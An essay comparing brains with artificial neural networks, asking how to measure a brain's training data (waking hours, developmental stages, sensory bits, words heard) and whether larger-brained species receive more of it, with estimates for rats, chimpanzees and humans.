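# What counts as training data for a brain, and whether larger brains get more of it

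## Why a brain would need a figure for training data

Training data is whatever a learning system adjusts itself on. Engineers can count the words of text or games of Go used to train an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, because they put that data together. It isn't obvious what to count for a brain, whose training data nobody assembled, or what unit to use. The candidates include what a child sees, hears and is told, sleep, and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the nervous system the child starts with.

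People who compare brains with AI systems still need a figure for the brain's training data. The computation used to train a network depends on both the size of the network and the amount of data that passes through it, so brain size alone is not enough for the comparison. The data figure matters most when comparing species. If larger brains also get more data, training computation increases far more from a rat to a human than brain size does. Otherwise, the two increase by about the same factor.

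### What engineers count in a network

A network consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this across billions of tokens.

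The cost is easy to estimate. On the way through, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, as Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, points out for simple networks. That makes two operations. Working out the nudges takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. For a toy network of 1,000 parameters and a sentence of ten tokens, prediction takes 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000 FLOP and correction takes another 40,000, for a total of 60,000. A million such sentences take 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a graphics chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could in principle do in under a thousandth of a second. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close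 to the 3.14 × 10²³ that *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses.

Doubling either factor doubles the compute required, but the two doublings don't necessarily improve performance equally. How best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two factors (the compute-optimal ratio) is a separate question.

### The same quantities in a brain

The usual counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, the junction where one neuron's signal passes to another. Synapses change with experience, and a brain stores much of what it learns in them. A human brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The match is loose, but there is some reason to think a synapse is a comparable thing from one species to the next: according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the average excitatory synapse in the cortex is about the same size in small brains and large ones.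 (Within one cortical area of one animal, sizes can differ by a factor of about 30, so "average" is doing a lot of work there.)

The standard reference for the brain's processing speed is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most builds the figure up from single cells, and he explains the arithmetic in a shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to compute, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

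Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, and puts less than 10% on the requirement being above 10²¹. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not whether a cleverer design would need far fewer. He doesn't claim that the brain is "equivalent" to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he doubts that the phrase has one clear meaning.

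The range could be too low or too high. If every neuron needed a model as detailed as one existing artificial model of a single neuron, the total would rise to about 10²¹. But neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary. The range is meant to cover learning as well as signalling, though he calls the amount of computation needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty. Tripling the brain figure to match networks, where two thirds of the operations go on correction, would therefore count learning twice.

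So parameters have a counterpart, and so does speed. Tokens don't.

### Lifetime compute

There is a way to get a total without settling the matter, which is to multiply speed by time. Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range applies to this estimate too, so anything from 10²² to 10²⁶ is about as defensible as the central value. That value is only about three times GPT-3's training compute, and Google's PaLM had passed it by 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes a figure of roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM.

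This calculation counts seconds instead of tokens. It counts every second equally, whether the child is reading, asleep or staring at a wall, so the result would be the same for someone who grew up in a dark room. That may be fine for measuring how much work a brain has done, but it doesn't measure the data available for the brain to learn from.

Cotra wanted the number to forecast when it would become affordable to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used the brain as evidence of how much computation might suffice. But "the computation that trained the human brain" has no single obvious reading, as Epoch AI observes in its guide to the forecast, so she worked through six hypotheses. One counts all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons and comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the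 lifetime figure.

She gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only 5%, and even then raised its central estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP. Several of her reasons are about data. At human reading speed, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 100 billion seconds, or a hundred lifetimes as she counted them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing *StarCraft II*, trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. Neither came close to the kind of AI she was asking about. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, for instance about faces or solid objects, that an untrained network has to learn. Her other main objection was that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, a well-funded company could already have paid for it, and none had produced such a system.

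Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brain-like AI, defended the raw figure on the condition that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very unlike today's networks, one that people could understand and write down but haven't yet discovered. In that case, he said, the data needs of present networks are no guide to those of the new algorithm, and no such system is on the market because nobody knows the algorithm yet. He also argued that the thousandfold multiplier counts the inefficiency of human engineering twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons into operations on human-built machines. If anything, he expected a multiplier below one, because simulating a 30-neuron circuit that generates a rhythm takes far more computation than calculating a sine wave directly.

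The double-counting argument is a good one where the cost of *running* a brain-like system is concerned. On data, though, Byrnes's conclusion is more or less sitting in his premises. A system with the brain's learning algorithm would learn as much from 30 years of experience as a person does only if 30 years of experience is really all that the person had to go on, and whether inherited expectations count as extra training data is exactly the thing in dispute. (He was candid that he didn't quite believe his assumptions, and was arguing about what would follow from them.)

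### What "brain size" measures

The other half of the comparison is brain size. A brain is easy to weigh, but its weight is a poor guide to what it contains.

A published debate about AI progress between Shulman and Yudkowsky includes the rule that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. The numbers come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose laboratory counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and sampling it. With these exponents, a brain with ten times the neurons is about 40 times heavier in a rodent and about 13 times heavier in a primate. A brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kg under the rodent rule and about 1.45 kg, close to the weight of a human brain, under the primate rule.

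Rodent neurons get bigger as their number goes up, and primate neurons hardly do. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found much the same split in the cerebral cortex across 41 species. Cortical mass rose with the number of neurons to the power of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in all the others together, though the second decimal place shouldn't be given much weight. For whole brains, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives exponents of 1.5 for rodents and rabbits and 1.02 for insectivores, so primates aren't the only mammals that pack neurons at a near-constant density.

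A heavier brain doesn't always have more neurons in its cortex. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g and a capybara's 76 g, yet the monkey has more than three times as many cortical neurons. Neuron counts can mislead too. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, against 16 billion in the human cortex alone. Human neurons are also concentrated in the cerebellum, though less so, with 69 billion there. Most of those are tiny granule cells that receive only a handful of synapses each, so they add many neurons to the total but few synapses.

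For the three animals that come up most often in these comparisons, the rough numbers are:

| | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 200 million | 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The human neuron count comes from *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012). The chimpanzee entry is inferred from *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which reports that humans have about three times the neurons of gorillas and orangutans. A chimpanzee's count should be close to theirs. The synapse figures for the rat and the chimpanzee use the human ratio of about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

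That ratio probably understates the gap between rat and human. One common type of cortical neuron has about 8,000 synapses in a mouse and an estimated three to four times as many in a human, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. If something similar holds across the whole brain, a human has 430 times as many neurons as a rat but well over a thousand times as many synapses. Synapses are the better match for parameters, but few species have reliable whole-brain counts of them, so most comparisons use neurons instead. One decent argument for using neurons comes from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011), which estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. If energy use reflects activity, the neuron count should at least track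 how much processing a brain does per second.

### What "more data" could mean

"Data grows with brain size" can express three different claims, and people slide between them easily.

The idea that larger brains go with more training data can mean three things. It can mean that larger brains *need* more data, because an animal with more synapses to set needs more experience before the extra ones are useful. Mathematics or experiments on artificial networks might support this claim about learning without any study of animals. It can mean that larger brains *receive* more data. To test that, someone has to find out how long young animals spend growing up and what reaches their senses in that time. Or it can mean that larger brains *benefit* more from data, so that one additional month of experience improves a large brain more than it improves a small one.

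None of these implies the others. An animal might need more experience than it gets, if predators or hunger cut its youth short, or get far more than it needs, because its body grows slowly for reasons unrelated to its brain. And a brain that learns more from each month of experience could reach a given level of skill in fewer months, and so need less data for that skill, even though it would need more to learn everything it can.

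To put numbers on any of this, write N for brain size, counted in synapses where possible, and D for the amount of data in some stated unit. Then suppose

D ∝ Nᵃ

where a is the data exponent. If a = 0, a larger brain gets no more data than a small one. If a = 1, data grows in step with size, and ten times the synapses go with ten times the data. At a = 0.5, they go with about three times as much.

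Training compute is proportional to size times data, so if data grows as Nᵃ, where N is size, compute grows as N¹⁺ᵃ. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives the same relation for artificial networks. With neurons standing in for synapses, a human's training compute is about 430 times a rat's if a = 0, about 9,000 times if a = 0.5 and about 185,000 times if a = 1. Over the same range of a, it is only 3 to 9 times a chimpanzee's. The exponent therefore largely determines the estimate across the mammals, though it hardly matters among close relatives.

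A value of a is hard to interpret without the units used to measure brain size and data. Suppose data grows as the square root of brain mass across rodents. Rodent brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so the exponent would be 0.5 against mass but 0.8 against neuron number. In primates, the same square-root law would give 0.55 against neuron number. The unit of data can also change the exponent, since hours of experience needn't grow at the same rate as bits or words.

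The data a brain needs and the data it receives also have separate exponents, which could differ greatly. If brains needed data in proportion to their size (a = 1) but received it only in proportion to the fourth root of their size (a = 0.25), a human would need 430 times as much data as a rat but would get only four to five times as much.

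## Time as the measure: hours of experience and stages of development

The simplest candidate for a brain's training data is time spent awake. For someone who has been awake 16 hours a day up to the age of 18, that comes to

18 years × 365.25 days × 16 hours ≈ 105,000 hours

or about 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds. A total of this kind, waking hours lived up to a stated age, is a count of experience-hours. It is well under the billion seconds in Cotra's lifetime estimate because she counted up to age 32 and included the nights. Sixteen hours is too many for small children, who might be awake for only 12, but correcting for that takes just several per cent off the total.

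The count requires only an age and a rough idea of how long the animal sleeps, so it works for any species. Whoever does the counting must also decide where to stop.

### When to stop counting

An engineer knows when a network's training ended, because somebody ended it, and the parameters usually stay fixed afterwards. Synapses go on changing until death. There are several plausible places to stop the count for a brain, and humans and chimpanzees compare quite differently at each of them:

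| Counting stops at | Human | Chimpanzee | Human ÷ chimpanzee | Implied data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaning | 3 years, 18,000 hours | 4.5 years, 26,000 hours | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| End of most brain growth | 7 years, 41,000 hours | 5 years, 29,000 hours | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Sexual maturity | 13 years, 76,000 hours | 7 years, 41,000 hours | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| First birth | 19 years, 111,000 hours | 13 years, 76,000 hours | 1.5 | 0.3 |
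| Death after a long life | 80 years, 468,000 hours | 60 years, 351,000 hours | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The chimpanzee ages of 7 and 60 come from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which summarizes his work for Open Philanthropy. The other ages are round figures, and most could reasonably be a year or two higher or lower. The table uses 16 waking hours a day for both species, but chimpanzees sleep an hour or two longer than people, so their totals should be perhaps a tenth lower.

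The last column gives the power of brain size that would produce each ratio, given that a human has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee. Two species are too few to fit a law. But the exponent ranges from −0.4 to 0.6 for the same two species depending on when the counting stops, which is a reason to check that endpoint before trusting any estimate.

Weaning is the worst of the five. Humans wean earlier than the other great apes, and Hawkes and Finlay (2018), in *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history*, point out that the difference is larger still relative to the maturity of the brain. They suggest that human ancestors came to depend on foods such as deeply buried tubers, which small children can't dig up. Grandmothers could, so mothers could stop nursing and have the next baby sooner. A three-year-old human has plainly not finished learning, and if they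 are right, the age of weaning depends on who can feed the child.

Brain growth is more relevant, but the brain keeps adjusting after it stops growing. According to Hawkes and Finlay, children need 10 to 13 years of experience before they can distinguish faces and expressions as well as adults do. The brain reaches nearly its full volume several years earlier.

First birth ends the juvenile period, which runs from weaning to first reproduction. A long childhood may not be for learning. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (Hawkes, 2023) cites studies of hunter-gatherers in which size and strength explained the gap between children's and adults' foraging better than teaching or long practice did. These findings matter more for explaining why childhood is long than for counting data, since the brain gets those hours of experience whatever childhood is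 for.

Counting experience up to death also has some merit, especially for humans. Carl Shulman, who researches AI forecasting, remarked in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people keep playing as adults, which is very unusual among animals. But what a woman learns between 40 and 80 can't explain what she could do at 40.

That suggests counting hours only up to the age when the animal showed the ability in question. A network's token count likewise covers the data the network had seen when it was tested. If the question is why an adult human can do things that an adult chimpanzee can't, the relevant age is early adulthood, near first birth, when the human has had about one and a half times as many hours of experience.

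### Why published comparisons disagree

Comparisons of how long humans and chimpanzees spend learning seem to conflict. According to Davidson's longer report, chimpanzees learn for "about the same length of time" as humans. Shulman emphasises that humans have a longer childhood than chimpanzees, and a much longer one than most other animals. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates that chimpanzees get about 10⁸ seconds of data in a lifetime and humans about 10⁹, a tenfold difference.

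Davidson and Shulman don't really disagree. Davidson's summary puts human learning time at one to two times a chimpanzee's, on the grounds that chimpanzees mature at around 7 and can live to 60. If humans reach puberty at 13 and can live to 80, the ratio is 1.9 for age at maturity and 1.3 for lifespan. Wild female chimpanzees mature nearer to 10, which would lower the first ratio to 1.3 too. Davidson calls this "about the same" because he was looking for a threefold difference, to match the difference in brain size, and didn't find one. Shulman was listing ways in which humans invest more in their brains than other animals do, and a childhood about half again as long belongs on that list.

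Cannell's factor of ten is harder to reproduce. No row of the table comes close to it, and elsewhere in the same discussion he credits humans with only a twofold extension of training. The two figures may have different stopping points, since a chimpanzee reaches 10⁸ waking seconds at about age five, while a human reaches 10⁹ at 47. Rounding to the nearest power of ten could also explain the gap. At first birth the totals are 2.7 × 10⁸ seconds for the chimpanzee and 4.0 × 10⁸ for the human. The midpoint between 10⁸ and 10⁹ on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 × 10⁸, so the chimpanzee's total rounds down to 10⁸ and the human's rounds up to 10⁹, which turns a ratio of 1.5 into a ratio of 10.

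His argument doesn't depend on the tenfold gap, because he thinks the important difference is that human experience includes what other people have already learned. But anyone who uses the two numbers as measurements of time will overstate the difference between the species several times over.

### A common clock for developing brains

All of these counts start at birth, which is a poor starting point for comparing brains because species are born at different stages of development. Hawkes and Finlay report that mice and rats are born with brains about as mature as a human fetus's four or five months into pregnancy. A newborn guinea pig, which can already see, hear and walk, is closer in brain maturity to a three-year-old child.

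An alternative is to measure developmental time, meaning progress through the sequence of events that build a brain. Comparing species this way requires putting their events on one scale. Barbara Finlay's group at Cornell University has worked on such a scale for decades, and *Modeling Transformations of Neurodevelopmental Sequences across Mammalian Species* (Workman, Charvet and colleagues, 2013) presents the main version. It compiles dates for 271 events in 18 species, including rodents, cats, sheep, macaques, humans and six marsupials. An event might be the formation of a particular kind of neuron, the first wrapping of a nerve fibre in insulating myelin, the point when the brain reaches 40% of its adult weight, or an early behaviour such as walking.

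For 271 events in 18 species, there are 4,878 dates. Only 1,010 of them were found in the literature, and the model predicts the rest. Eye opening was the best covered event, with observations in 16 species.

It does so by giving each event a score e between 0 (the earliest) and 1 (the latest), the same for every species, and giving each species a straight line:

ln(days since conception) = c + s × e

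Here ln is the natural logarithm, c sets how soon a species' brain development starts, and s sets how slowly it then proceeds. A computer adjusts the scores and the lines together until the predicted dates fit the observed ones as closely as possible. The six marsupials share a single value of s because there were too few observations to estimate s for each species.

Because the line predicts the logarithm of the date, how many times longer a slower species takes varies from event to event. Suppose the earliest event happens on day 10 in a small animal and day 30 in a large one, and the latest happens on day 30 in the small animal and day 1,000 in the large one. The large animal's date is 3 times the small one's for the earliest event and 33 times for the latest. An event halfway along the scale comes on about day 17 in the small animal and day 173 in the large one, a ratio of 10.

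Hawkes and Finlay say that a mouse takes about 30 days to reach the last of the 271 events, and a human takes about 1,000 days.

The correlation between the model's values and the observed dates was 0.993. A model with 302 adjustable numbers should fit fairly well, so Workman and colleagues also removed each observation in turn, refitted the model and predicted the missing date. The correlation was still 0.982. Because the dates span a very wide range, individual predictions can be off by a noticeable percentage even when the correlation is this high. The model needed only two exceptions to the common order. Neurons of the cerebral cortex form relatively late in every group except the rodents and rabbits, and retinal neurons form late in the cat.

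The pace of the schedule bears on training data, and it follows adult brain size very closely. Larger brains take longer to go through the same events. Between a mouse, with about 70 million neurons, and a human, with 86 billion, the time needed to finish grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Hawkes and Finlay compared brain growth in macaques, chimpanzees and humans, and found that human brains take as long to grow as expected for their size.

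Cell biology doesn't fix the link between brain size and development time, since marsupial brains develop much more slowly than those of placental mammals. Within the placental mammals, though, evolution doesn't seem to change the two separately. Selection for either a bigger brain or slower development also produces the other. So a larger-brained animal could get more hours of experience merely because its brain takes longer to build, whether or not it has any use for them.

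### Stages or hours?

Every species gets the same amount of training data if we measure it in developmental stages, so the data exponent is 0, but larger brains get more if we measure it in hours. These results are compatible because the first follows from how the model defines its scale, which runs from 0 to 1 for every animal. Finlay's group discovered that one order of events fits so many species, and that the hours per stage increase with brain size.

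Hours are the better measure of data, I-beams and scaffolding being one thing and what passes through the finished rooms another.

A stage of development describes how much of the brain has formed, and an animal can reach it with a great deal of experience or with none. At birth, with no waking hours in the world, a guinea pig has a brain about as developed as that of a three-year-old child, who has had up to 18,000 such hours.

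Outside experience doesn't seem to change the schedule much either. Hawkes and Finlay find no halt or acceleration in the brain's basic construction around birth, apart from a burst of new synapses that appears timed to the start of life outside the womb or burrow. If the stages measured learning from the world, we would expect them to speed up once outside experience began.

An hour of experience may still matter more at some stages of development than at others. Some parts of the brain depend on experience during a limited window, and if that window lengthens along with the rest of development, a larger-brained animal has more time to gather examples before it closes. It may not, because development in the mammalian cortex doesn't stretch perfectly evenly (Paolino, Haines and colleagues, 2023, *Non-uniform temporal scaling of developmental processes in the mammalian cortex*).

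The model also covers only early development. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* puts its limit at a thousand days after conception, or about two years after birth. If a child is awake 16 hours a day, she has by then had about 11% of the waking hours she will have had by 18. Evidence about the other 89% has to come from a separate body of work on correlations with how long different animals take to grow up.

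### Mouse hours and elephant hours

An hour may not contain the same amount of data for every animal, although counting hours assumes it does. A mouse's heart beats about 600 times a minute and an elephant's about 30. If their brains differed in speed by the same ratio, an hour would contain twenty times as much data for the mouse.

One way to check is to flash a light faster and faster until the animal can no longer tell it from a steady one. The rate at which this happens, called the critical flicker fusion frequency, measures how finely the visual system divides up time. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) compared this rate across 34 vertebrate species. Small animals and those with fast metabolisms tended to have higher rates. The rates ranged from about 15 flashes a second in the leatherback turtle to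 about 120 in a ground squirrel, with humans at around 60.

A small animal may well get more distinguishable moments out of an hour, but between a mouse and an elephant this would only reduce the elephant's advantage, not eliminate it. A mouse can have its first litter at about two months and an elephant its first calf at about 12 years, so the elephant has roughly 72 times as long. Even if the mouse's vision were eight times as fast as the elephant's, which is the entire range from turtle to squirrel and surely too generous, the elephant would still be ahead by a factor of nine. With 70 million neurons in the mouse and 257 billion in the elephant, the data exponent for this pair would fall from about 0.5 to just under 0.3.

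The true correction is probably smaller. Flicker fusion measures the fastest change the eye can follow, and most of what an animal sees changes far more slowly. Filming a sleeping cat at 120 frames a second instead of 60 doubles the frames but adds almost nothing to learn. Judging by Herculano-Houzel's figures for glucose use per neuron, brain tissue also doesn't seem to slow down in larger animals the way the heart does. An hour is a good enough unit for comparing mammals whose childhoods differ by a factor of ten or more, though it isn't quite fixed. For humans and chimpanzees, where the whole difference is a factor of 1.5, even a modest correction would matter.

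### The learner driver

How much data a brain needs to learn a skill depends entirely on what one counts as data. To show that it needs little, people often point out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies that build self-driving cars have needed years of work and billions of miles of data.

A 17-year-old who gets 40 hours of driving practice has already been awake for about 99,000 hours before she starts, some 2,500 times as long. She has probably spent many hundreds of those hours as a passenger, and she has learned to judge distances, guess where a cyclist is heading, read signs and follow instructions. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn all of these skills from its driving data.

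An experiment with video games gives some idea of how much earlier knowledge helps. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that ladders, monsters and keys no longer looked like what they were. Players took under two minutes to finish the original, but more than 20 when the main visual cues were all disguised. The disguises didn't change players' ability to learn, but kept them from using what they already knew. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge came from their own lives and how much they inherited.

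Counting all 99,000 hours overestimates the experience that went into the skill, since piano lessons presumably contribute little to parallel parking. The hours of practice are a lower limit and the hours of the whole life are an upper limit, more than three orders of magnitude higher. Hours alone can't narrow this range, because a count of hours doesn't show which experiences were useful.

Whether to count the teenager's 40 hours of driving or her 17 years of life depends on the network she is being compared with. If the network starts from nothing, the fair figure is her whole life. If it has already trained on a vast amount of other material before getting some driving data, it makes sense to compare the earlier training with her 17 years and the later training with her 40 hours. It doesn't work to compare her 40 hours with all of the network's training.

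Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life counts, but doesn't think it removes the puzzle. If it did, he argues, engineers could give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done, and he knows of no algorithm that could do it. Given his argument, we can't assume that a fair count of hours would make the gap disappear, though the argument doesn't establish how large the remaining gap is, since nobody has run quite that test.

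Practice hours measure how quickly an animal learns one more skill, so they are the wrong figure for comparing training data between species. An animal that learns a maze in half the trials may have had much more training data earlier in life.

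## Content as the measure: sensory bits, words and passes through the network

To distinguish an hour in a busy market from an hour in a dark cupboard, a count of training data needs a rate as well as a length of time:

data = waking seconds × data per second

The rate can also change the comparison between species. Suppose waking time grows as Nᵗ and the rate grows as Nʳ, where N is brain size. Total data then grows as Nᵗ⁺ʳ, so the data exponent is t + r. If every animal takes in data at the same rate, r is 0, and counting content gives the same exponent as counting hours. Comparing a person with a rat therefore depends on whether larger brains have higher rates, though the size of the rate still matters when comparing a person with a machine.

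Published rates for people run from about ten bits a second to more than a billion. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024.)

### What the eye sends

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded the signals of cells in guinea pig retinas while showing the retinas films of natural scenes. The films included the kinds of motion an eye encounters in life, such as the jump when it changes direction and the slight jitter when it rests on something. They played each film, which lasted under half a minute, 60 to 100 times.

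The repeats separate signal from noise. If a cell fires differently at different moments of the film, the difference may carry information about the scene. If it fires differently at the same moment on different runs, that difference is noise. So, with both terms measured in bits per second:

information rate = total variability − variability between repeats

Cells sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on their type. About 100,000 of these cells send fibres down a guinea pig's optic nerve, and adding up their rates type by type gives 875,000 bits a second.

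Koch and colleagues extrapolated the usual figure for a human eye, about 10⁷ bits a second, from the guinea pig. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, ten times as many as a guinea pig's, and if each fibre carries as much, the total is about nine million bits a second. This total assumes, as they acknowledged, that each cell sends independent information. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals partly repeat one another and the brain gets less than the total.

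The rate per cell also varies. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells in an earlier experiment, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. The total for a million fibres depends heavily on assumptions about how spikes carry information. If each fibre fires once a second, *Sensory Metrics of Neuromechanical Trust* (2017) gives 10 million bits a second when the exact timing of each spike carries information, and 150,000 when only the average firing rate does. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the ceiling for the human optic nerve at 100 million, assuming that strong stimuli drive every fibre at 50 spikes a second and each spike carries two bits. The figure from Koch and colleagues is the better guide to ordinary seeing because it rests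 on natural scenes, though it could easily be several times too high.

The point of measurement matters even more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the retina discards over nine tenths of this before the signal leaves the eye. Beyond the optic nerve, *The restless brain* estimates that only 10,000 bits a second reach the input layer of the visual cortex. That looks low, because Zheng and Meister divide this part of the cortex into about 10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each. Each module would then receive one bit a second, yet they estimate about ten for a single cortical neuron.

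### Ten bits a second of behaviour

An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for a dozen activities, including 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 7 for *Tetris*, 10 for *StarCraft*, and 28 to 50 for reading, speaking and recognising objects. They use ten bits a second as a round figure for all these activities.

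In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking, so the time spent perceiving is separate from the time spent moving. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder took in the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. That rate excludes the time spent moving, so slow fingers don't explain why it is low.

The gap between ten bits and the optic nerve's ten million comes mostly from what each figure counts. The optic nerve figure counts every difference in the scene that changes the cells' firing, including the grain of the typist's paper and the shadow of her hand, while the typing figure counts only differences that change the text. Zheng and Meister treat the force of each keystroke as noise because it doesn't affect the task. The same activity can also have two rates, depending on how it is described.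 *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second when it is described by its sounds and about 13 when it is described by its words.

Narrow counting doesn't explain everything. The eye handles a million channels at once, but people can pursue only one deliberate task at a time, and Zheng and Meister say they know of no convincing account of why. (They compare cones with behaviour, which makes their gap a factor of 10⁸.)

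Critics have mostly questioned the scope of the ten-bit figure. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts it for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious ones such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, the lower levels of the nervous system and the surroundings. A count of task outcomes includes none of these.

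The more important claim for training data is that the limit of ten bits a second also applies to learning. A person who absorbed information at that rate day and night for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister answer the objection that the brain learns unconsciously from all the images it receives by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex rewired itself to some extent, but if the stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to 40, learning the new range perfectly means acquiring only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

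That is a fair estimate of what the kittens retained, but their training data is what they learned it from. A record of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias can contain up to 1,000 bits, though it provides only about four bits of information about the bias. An engineer who says that a network trained on 300 billion tokens is counting the data it was given, which corresponds to the full record of tosses. The kittens needed a great many images to acquire their two bits, and those images correspond to the tokens. Ten bits a second may well be a decent estimate of how fast people can deliberately memorize things, but it is far too low for the data that passes through a brain while it adjusts itself.

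The optic nerve figure errs in the other direction. A rate in bits does not depend on what the signals are about. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* argues that this is an advantage when studying a sense cell, since each cell feeds many circuits with different purposes. It is less of an advantage when studying learning, because the flicker of leaves outside the window can contain more bits than a change in a parent's expression.

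### Words

Words are the unit closest to a language model's tokens, and researchers can count them by recording what children hear. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, set out upper and lower bounds:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Words per month | 100,000 | 1 million |
| By age 5 | 6 million | 60 million |
| By age 20 | 30 million | 200 million, or 400 million with heavy reading |

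He compared these with about 10¹² tokens for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind. Chinchilla's total is over 1,000 times that of the 20-year-old who reads the most, and about 100,000 times that of a five-year-old at the low end.

The gap has grown since. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that American children encounter 3 to 7 million words a year, which comes to no more than 100 million by age 12, when their grammar is much like an adult's. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Many companies keep their totals secret, so there is often no figure for the newest models.

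A network may not need all of its extra data to learn what a child learns. Wilcox and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to test how much a network could learn from about as much language as a child gets. Teams trained language models on at most 100 million words of English, or 10 million in a harder version. More than half of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% of it was meant for children or suitable for them. One test gave a model two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checked whether it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The best models scored within a few percentage points of people.

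That same year, Frank had written that language models trained on human-like amounts of data produced incoherent text at best. This was too pessimistic about grammar. But grammar is a small part of what a 12-year-old knows, and a test of sentence pairs doesn't measure the ability that interested Frank most, learning a new task such as a board game from a short explanation. The contest also used only English, and its models received text already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

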